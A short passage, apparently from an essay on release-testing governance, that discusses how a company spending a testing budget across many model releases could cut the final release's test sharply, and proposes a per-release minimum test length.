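A known end creates a different temptation, which is to make one large cut in testing before the last release. A day cut before the fiftieth release affects only that release and uses 0.02 points of the budget. If the company has saved a single point, it can cut fifty days at once and release the last model after a ten-day test without exceeding its budget. Managers who expect to lose any unused allowance have a reason to do so. The O'Brien-Fleming method also leaves most of its allowance for the end, but its final test has the most data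 behind it, which is not true of the company's last release.

Wu and colleagues' schedule has no last step to wait for, but it lets the first change use up to half of the total. Either way, the board needs a second limit on what any one release may use, such as a minimum of 45 days even when plenty of the budget is left.
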